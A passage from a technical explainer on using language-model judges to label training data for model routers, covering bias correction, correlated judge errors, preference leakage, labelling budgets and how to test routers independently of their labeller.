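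Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 runs by the cheap model. On another 200 runs, it passes 156, but only 132 pass the tests. The judge therefore overrates the model by 12 points, and the corrected success rate is 68%. If the judge wrongly passed 30 of the 200 runs and wrongly failed 6, the standard error is 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 from the 200 test results alone. Adding the 10,000 judge labels reduces the standard error about as much as testing 66 more runs would.

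Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no better at the task than the model it assesses, no unbiased correction can more than double the effective size of the gold set, however many judge labels there are. In their experiments, the effective size more than doubled only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. A frontier labeller could therefore save more gold labels on the cheap models in a router's pool than on the top tier, where it is assessing models about as good as itself.

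They also show that a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can still overrate one model by ten points and underrate another by ten, which can reverse their ranking. For example, suppose a judge marks any answer to a yes-or-no question wrong if it differs from its own. If every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong, the best model gets the lowest score, because the judge marks each extra correct answer wrong. A developer therefore needs to measure the judge's bias separately for each model in the pool.

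Prediction-powered inference corrects the average but not the individual labels, which is its main weakness for training a router. A developer can apply it separately to each kind of step, but each kind then needs its own gold labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is right on average at any sample size, though it can be noisy. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites earlier work in which the method sometimes did worse than gold labels alone when there were very few gold labels, and sets a minimum of 15. A refined version gives less weight to an unhelpful judge, but it is guaranteed to do no worse than gold labels alone only for large samples.

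Design-based correction lets a developer collect more gold labels where the judge seems unreliable. The developer decides and records the chance π(q) that each example gets a gold label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, leave the judge's label G unchanged if there is no gold label, and otherwise replace it with

G + (H − G) / π(q)

where H is the gold label. This is the correction that Tsiourvas and colleagues apply to routing logs, except that the developer knows the probabilities, so the average is right however biased the judge is.

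These values are hard to train on because they can be extreme. If the judge passes a run that had a 5% chance of a gold check, and the run fails the check, its new label is 1 − 1/0.05 = −19. A student could in principle learn from such labels but would need a great many of them. The method also fails if some kinds of step had no chance of a gold label, or if staff picked the gold examples by hand, because π is then unknown.

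### Letting the labeller name several answers

*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* also tests, on six text classification tasks, how well a student learns from labels that list several possible answers. On one task, sorting questions into six types, GPT-3.5 was right 71% of the time when it gave a single answer. When the prompt asked for every possible answer, it gave 1.7 on average, and these included the right one 89% of the time.

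A small student model then has to work out which candidate is right. It starts by treating all the candidates for an example as equally likely. After that, its training target for candidate j is its own current probability for j, as a share of what it gives to the whole list:

q_j = p_j / Σ p_k (summed over the candidates)

Learning from clear examples thus helps the student settle the unclear ones. The student reached 87.8% on test questions, compared with 81.0% for a student trained on single answers and 97.8% for one trained on human labels. With GPT-4o as the labeller, it reached 96.4%.

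A student that learns from the labeller's top two answers can recover the truth if the right label is more common than any single wrong one. In symbols, let R(c, c′) be the share of examples of true class c that carry the wrong label c′. The condition, which assumes a simplified setting with unlimited data, is that for every wrong label c′,

R(c, c′) + (total share of wrong labels for c) < 1

Suppose the labels on steps that truly need the mid tier are 40% mid, 35% low and 25% high. The left side is 0.35 + 0.60 = 0.95, so the condition holds. If the labels are instead 40% mid, 45% low and 15% high, the left side is 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05 and the condition fails. A labeller that tends to underestimate difficulty could easily produce the second pattern.

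With only two tiers, a list that names both contains no information. With more tiers, majority collapse is a risk because the student settles doubtful cases using its own predictions, which lean towards the most common tier. The method also still relies on some trusted labels, since the researchers used each dataset's validation set to choose the training settings.

### Dropping doubtful labels

A developer can also let the labeller abstain, or discard its low-confidence labels. This removes errors if confidence tracks accuracy, but it changes which situations the labels cover. Suppose 150 of 1,000 steps need the strong model, and the filter keeps 90% of the easy steps and 40% of the hard ones. The share of hard steps in the training data falls from 15% to 7%, and the router learns to send steps to the strong model too rarely.

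Getting gold labels for doubtful examples is usually better than throwing them away. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses two models to judge pairs of good and bad responses. A pair stays in the training data if both judges approve it and every score is at least 3 out of 5. It goes to a person if the judges disagree, and is removed if both reject it or any score is 1.

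Repeated answers from the same labeller can show which labels are unstable. In *CompOrca* (2026), a model checked a large set of training examples five times for responses that did not comply with the user's request. More than half of the responses it flagged on any one pass went unflagged on at least one other pass.

A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with only 19.5% of the flags. But on 450 responses with human labels, it found just 8.7% of the non-compliant ones, so a developer who kept only the flags that both models agreed on would have lost more than 90% of the real cases.

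### Votes among labellers

Several labellers can outvote one labeller's mistake only if they don't all make it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for how many independent votes k judges are worth:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges is worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

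The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The task exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and counted the majority answer of 100 annotators as correct.

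Newer frontier models are more accurate, but they share many of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. It was right 93.3% of the time, because their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges worth only 1.4 independent votes. Using models from different companies did not help much, since they shared errors about as often as three Gemini models did.

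Mixing strong and weak judges makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six frontier models, the number of effective votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 and accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was better than either of these panels.

More complex ways of combining votes add little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's typical errors, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted examples per dataset to choose between several voting rules, and chose a plain majority on each of eight factuality datasets. Trusted examples are probably more useful for finding the best single labeller.

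Labellers can also start to agree more with one another without becoming more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that after Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the labelling guidelines of three benchmarks, five judges agreed more with one another but no more with the human labels.

When labellers disagree on a step, at least one of them must be wrong, so that is a good reason to get a gold label for it. But some steps on which they all agree should also get gold labels, since a developer has no other way to find the errors they share.

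### Dividing a fixed budget

Extra judge labels reduce random error but not systematic error. Suppose the judge's average label for one kind of step is off by b, and the gold labels for that kind of step have a standard deviation of σ. With more than (σ/b)² gold labels, their average is typically closer to the truth than the judge's, however many judge labels there are. In the worked example, σ is 0.5 and the judge is off by 0.25, so the threshold is four gold labels. If the judge were off by 0.03, the threshold would be about 278.

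A developer who combines the two kinds of label can calculate the best split for estimating an average. If a judge label costs c_g and a gold label costs c_h, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best share of examples to give a gold label is

π = √[(c_g / c_h) × E / (V − E)]

where V is the variance of the gold labels and E is the judge's mean squared error. For yes-or-no labels, E is simply the judge's error rate.

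Suppose a judge label costs six cents and an execution label costs $8, roughly what the RIVO team and Applied Compute paid. Suppose also that the cheap model succeeds on 70% of steps, so V is 0.21. The table shows how the formula would divide $4,000.

| Judge's error rate | Judge labels | Gold labels | Share of money spent on gold labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0 | 500 | 100% | 2.0 points |
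| 5% | 8,943 | 433 | 87% | 1.2 points |
| 10% | 5,551 | 458 | 92% | 1.5 points |
| 20% | 1,266 | 491 | 98% | 2.0 points |

Most of the money goes to gold labels in every case, even though a judge label costs less than a hundredth as much. When the judge's error rate is 10%, the combination of gold and judge labels is as precise as 882 gold labels, which would cost about $7,100. At 20%, the judge labels hardly help, and above about 21%, the best choice under the formula is to buy only gold labels.

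If the judge is more reliable on some steps than on others, the share of examples with gold labels should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. Steps with a 25% error rate should get gold labels five times as often as steps with a 1% error rate. This requires knowing where the judge is likely to be wrong, and its uncertainty was often a poor guide. On ordinary datasets, choosing examples by that uncertainty was only slightly different from choosing them at random. It was clearly better only on a dataset that Angelopoulos and colleagues had built from the judge's most and least certain cases.

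The developer also has to find V and E first, and Angelopoulos and colleagues used 200 gold labels for this when they had no similar data to learn from. The DARS experiments suggest that execution labels may need more than one run, which would raise their price and change the best split.

The formula finds the split that gives the most precise average, which is not necessarily the best split for training a router. *Full or Weak annotations?* (2023) studies how to split a labelling budget when training models that outline objects in images. Its method spends the budget in instalments. After each one, it trains models on different mixes of cheap and careful labels, estimates how much each kind of label would improve the results, and uses those estimates to choose which labels to buy next.

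A router developer could do the same with the first $1,000 of the $4,000, comparing routers by their success rate at a given cost on held-out gold examples. If doubling the judge labels no longer improves the router but doubling the gold labels still does, the remaining $3,000 should go to gold labels.

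## Testing a router independently of its labeller

A developer can test a trained router cheaply by running the labeller on new examples and counting how often the router agrees with it. But this measures how well the router imitates the labeller, so any mistake they share counts as a success.

### When the labeller also marks the test

Suppose 200 of 1,000 test steps need the strong model, and the labeller recognises 100 of these and makes no other mistakes. A router that copies the labeller scores 100% against the labeller's labels, although it is right on only 90% of the steps and misses half of those that need the strong model. A router that always chose correctly would score 90%, so a developer comparing the scores would pick the worse router. The 80.7% that CodeRabbit reported for its router also measures agreement with the labeller.

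The problem remains if the labeller scores the chosen models' responses instead of the router's choices. If it overrates a cheap model's answers to medical questions, the router learns to send medical questions to that model, and the labeller then overrates its answers again in the test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares judges' verdicts with known answers and reports that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A frontier labeller would therefore tend to overrate the cheaper models in a router's pool.

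In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) measured this effect using 60 search systems from a public competition. They scored the systems with Umbrela, a language model judge that grades how relevant a passage is to a query. Umbrela's scores and those of human assessors differed on which of two systems was better in 8% of pairs. When the team reordered every system's results by Umbrela's grades and scored them again, disagreement rose to 18%. Umbrela then scored twelve systems above 0.95 out of 1, while the human assessors scored the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72.

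The reordering did improve the systems according to the human assessors, so Umbrela's grades were useful for building a system even though they could no longer be used to test it. This is an extreme case, because the same grades produced both the ranking and the score, whereas a trained router reproduces its labels imperfectly. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that language model judges generally favoured search systems that used language models for ranking. The judges also had trouble detecting small but real differences between systems, and routers often differ by only a point or two.

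### Preference leakage

Preference leakage is a judge's tendency to favour a model trained on the output of the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the large models judge the copies against one another.

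Suppose a student wins a share w_own of its comparisons when its own teacher is the judge, and w_other when the rival's teacher is the judge. With w̄ as the average of the two, the leakage for that student is

(w_own − w̄) / w̄

and the published score averages this over the two students in a pair. A student that wins 60% of the time with its own teacher judging and 40% with the other has a score of 20%. The table shows the scores for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

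| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company, same series of models | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, and all the large scores came from pairs that included Gemini. The score can't show which judge was right. In a separate test against human verdicts, GPT-4 wrongly preferred responses from models trained on its output 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them. Adjusting its verdicts with a held-out set of examples reduced this difference to 7.3 points, but changing the prompt did not help.

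These figures probably overstate the risk for routers. A router writes no text, so it can't pick up the labeller's style as the students did. The leakage score was only 5.2% when the students learned from a teacher's choices between pairs of responses, which is closer to learning from routing labels. But a router can still learn to pick the models whose style the judge rates highly.

### Changing the judge in MultiTurnRoute

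*MultiTurnRoute* (November 2026) describes a router that relied on one judge for both labelling and testing, and checks whether this mattered. The router, Chain-of-Route, picks one of five Qwen3 models for each turn of a conversation. It predicts the quality of each model's response from the latest message and a running summary of the conversation. It estimates cost from how much of the conversation each model still has in its cache, since providers charge less for cached text.

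The team used 40,000 conversations (about 160,000 turns) from two public collections of chatbot logs and kept a fifth for testing. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored the training responses from 1 to 10 and also scored the test responses. The team had chosen it from four candidate judges because its scores had the highest correlation with the average human rating, at 0.84, on 500 responses each rated by three people from a group of 30.

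To find out whether the shared judge explained the results, the team had other judges relabel the training data, retrained three routers and scored them with a judge from a different model family. The table shows the area under each router's quality-cost curve, where a larger area is better.

| Training judge | Test judge | Chain-of-Route | Router that reads the full history | Router that reads only the latest message |
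|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.719 | 0.693 | 0.664 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.737 | 0.704 | 0.676 |

The order stayed the same and the gaps were similar, so Chain-of-Route's lead is not just an artefact of DeepSeek-V3.1. But part of it comes from tracking the cache, which saves money whichever judge scores the responses. In a trial with commercial providers, Chain-of-Route cost 19.7% less than the router that reads the full history. On short conversations, an ordinary text model with the same cache tracking did about as well as Chain-of-Route (0.735 against 0.730). Chain-of-Route could therefore have stayed first even with fairly poor labels.

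The retests also don't show how much the shared judge inflated the scores, because they replaced both the training judge and the test judge at once. Using both Opus and DeepSeek to score the router trained on Opus labels would give a direct estimate. The retests covered only three methods and one of the two collections.

A preserved ranking is even less informative about mistakes that all the judges make. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT, Claude and Grok judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. If DeepSeek and Claude both accept confident wrong answers, all three routers score too high and their ranking may not change.

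Nobody collected human ratings of the finished routers' responses, so the agreement with human ratings doesn't settle this. A high correlation can also hide a bias towards one model. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of two points, and a judge matches them perfectly except that it adds a point to every response from one of five equally good models. The correlation would still be about 0.98, but the extra point could easily change which model the router picks. DeepSeek-V3.1 saw only the first 1,000 characters of each earlier message. If the later judges had the same limit, none of them could catch a response that contradicted text after that point.

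### Step accuracy and whole runs

Even if every test label is correct, a router's accuracy on individual steps is not enough to predict how often an agent's runs will succeed. If a router makes the right choice on 95% of steps and its errors are independent, it will get through a 20-step run without a mistake 0.95^20, or 36%, of the time. That is also its success rate if every error is fatal. If only one error in five is fatal, the success rate is 0.99^20, or 82%.

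Average step accuracy also does not show where the errors occur. In TwinRouterBench's static test, which compares a router's choices with the stored labels, a step passes if the router picks the labelled tier or a higher one. ClawRouter, a router with hand-written rules, passed 80.8% of the 970 steps but failed 38 of the 40 SWE-bench runs. It picked the top tier for only 7 of the 168 SWE-bench steps that needed it. Yang and colleagues' error counts imply that it passed at most 52% of the SWE-bench steps and at least 96% of the steps in the other four sources.

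The static test is probably too strict about whole runs, though, because it fails a run for a single step routed below its label, without executing the run. UncommonRoute, the rule-based router mentioned earlier, failed 39 of the 40 runs on this test but solved 73 of 100 coding tasks when Yang and colleagues ran it live. The live tasks were different, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In a live run, a cheaper model can retry a failed step and succeed, or a later step can correct the mistake.

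Pass rates also mean little without costs, since a router that always chooses the top tier passes every step and every run. Yang and colleagues calculated savings in five ways. ClawRouter saved more than a router that copies the label of the most similar stored example in four of them, but less in the one that penalized failed runs most heavily. A developer should therefore choose the formula before seeing the results. Better classification doesn't guarantee better routing either, as SWE-Router showed, so the final test has to involve running the router live.

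### TwinRouterBench's live test

In the live test, each router chose a model before every call, and the projects' own unit tests determined whether the finished patch worked. Claude Opus 4.6, which had helped produce the training labels, had no part in scoring the results.

| Policy | Tasks solved out of 100 | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
| UncommonRoute, trained on the step labels | 75 | $25.66 |
| Nearest-neighbour router | 75 | $55.61 |
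| UncommonRoute, hand-written rules | 73 | $172.56 |
| Opus 4.6 alone | 74 | $54.73 |

The trained router cost 53% less than Opus. The version with hand-written rules cost more than three times as much as Opus alone, perhaps partly because switching models adds cost.

Yang and colleagues started with tasks that appeared in two existing sets of results, removed those they had used for the labels, and kept the first 100 in alphabetical order. The sample was therefore not random, and it contained only tasks from Astropy (18) and Django (82). Even as an estimate for similar tasks, a solve rate of 75% has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 points, so a lead of one task is too small to distinguish from chance.

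Because both policies attempted the same tasks, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores depends on how many tasks only one of them solved. Two runs of the same model can easily disagree on about 22 tasks in 100, as estimated earlier from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. That many disagreements would give the difference a standard error of √22, or about 4.7 tasks, so the router could plausibly be anywhere from eight tasks worse than Opus to ten better.

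The saving is more certain than the solve rate, but its value depends on what a failure costs. If the router really solves five fewer tasks in every 100, the $29 saving comes to less than $6 per lost task, and most companies would pay more than that to have a bug fixed. The benchmark's leaderboard adds only 60 cents to the cost for each unsolved task, so the trained router could have solved 48 fewer tasks than Opus, with its own model cost unchanged, and still ranked above it.

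The comparison also leaves out a cheap model working alone. DeepSeek-v3.2 runs cost about five cents each in the SWE-Router experiments, so 100 tasks might cost around $5. Suppose such a model solved 66 of them. A developer could then spend $25.66 to send a random 42% of the tasks to Opus and the rest to the cheap model, and expect to solve about 69. The trained router's 75 would be better by only a little more than one standard error.

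### A test procedure

A fair test needs new tasks, outcomes that don't come from the labeller, and simple policies for comparison. The developer should run the cheap model on every task and the strong model on every task. Those two results also give the expected accuracy of a random mix that costs the same as the router:

A_random = A_cheap + (A_strong − A_cheap) × (C − C_cheap) / (C_strong − C_cheap)

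Here A is accuracy, C_cheap and C_strong are the costs of using only the cheap model or only the strong one, and C is the router's cost. If the router's accuracy isn't higher than A_random, its choices are no better than random ones.

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 configurations on 800 queries. None beat a random mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same cost, and the worst was 10.5 points less accurate than the mix. The team then designed a router to avoid the faults they had found, but it didn't beat the random mix either, because the two models were well chosen and left little to gain from routing.

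Choosing a model at random from the whole pool is too easy a baseline. In *LLMRouterBench* results cited in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), random choice scored 48.8% and the best single model scored 68.0%. One learned router, RouterDC, scored 61.3%, so it beat random choice but not the single model. The best router scored 71.9%, below the 73.1% achieved by using the best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight. A developer should therefore also compare the router with a lookup table that assigns each kind of task a model chosen on the training data. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li and colleagues concluded that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

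Results by kind of task show whether the router does more than such a table could. Most of the commercial routers sent nearly all the queries from one source to one model, however hard the individual queries were. Under the decision rule, a router need not send the hardest queries to the strong model, because the strong model may fail on them too. Wang and colleagues also count it as a fault when a router doesn't escalate these queries, but in their own data, escalating the hardest fifth gave 6.3 points less accuracy than escalating the next hardest fifth. Success and cost for each kind of task are a better guide than whether the router escalates the hardest queries.

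Results on small groups of tasks can mislead, however. If the router and a baseline don't really differ on any of eight kinds of task, there is still about a one-in-three chance that at least one kind will show a difference of two standard errors or more. A single task can also dominate a group. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a configuration that led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, in which one task contributed an advantage of 0.300.

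Agent tests need repeated runs as well. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis showing that detecting a two-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a one-point gain about 36. With 100 similar tasks, it would take roughly five times as many runs. Few developers can afford that, so it is more practical to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and test whether the router stays within it.

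Human and execution checks are expensive, but to compare two routers that each pick one model per request, a developer needs to check only the requests they send to different models. With routers that pick a model at each step, the developer has to run the whole task with both, because one different choice changes the rest of the run.

To estimate a router's overall accuracy, the developer also has to check choices on which the router and the labeller agree. Suppose they agree on 900 of 1,000 choices, and the developer checks 50 of those and 50 of the other 100. If the router was right on 45 of the first 50 and 20 of the second 50, its estimated accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40%, or 85%. Nearly all the uncertainty in that estimate comes from the agreements because there are so many more of them, so most further checks should go there.

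Human reviewers should give their verdicts before seeing the labeller's. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to adopt it even when it was wrong. Dietz and colleagues also suggest planting some wrong labels to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

The developer should repeat the test whenever the pool changes, including when a provider updates a model. TwinRouterBench's live test, for example, used MiniMax M2.7 in a tier whose labels came from trials with M2.5. Chain-of-Route kept its lead in pools of two to six models, but its developers retrained it for each pool, so the result doesn't show that an existing router can handle a new model. A fixed set of tasks with reliable checks makes each retest cheaper, since the developer needs to run only the new model and the router. The developer should also run the new model alone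 on every task, because a cheap enough model may do better than the router and make it unnecessary.
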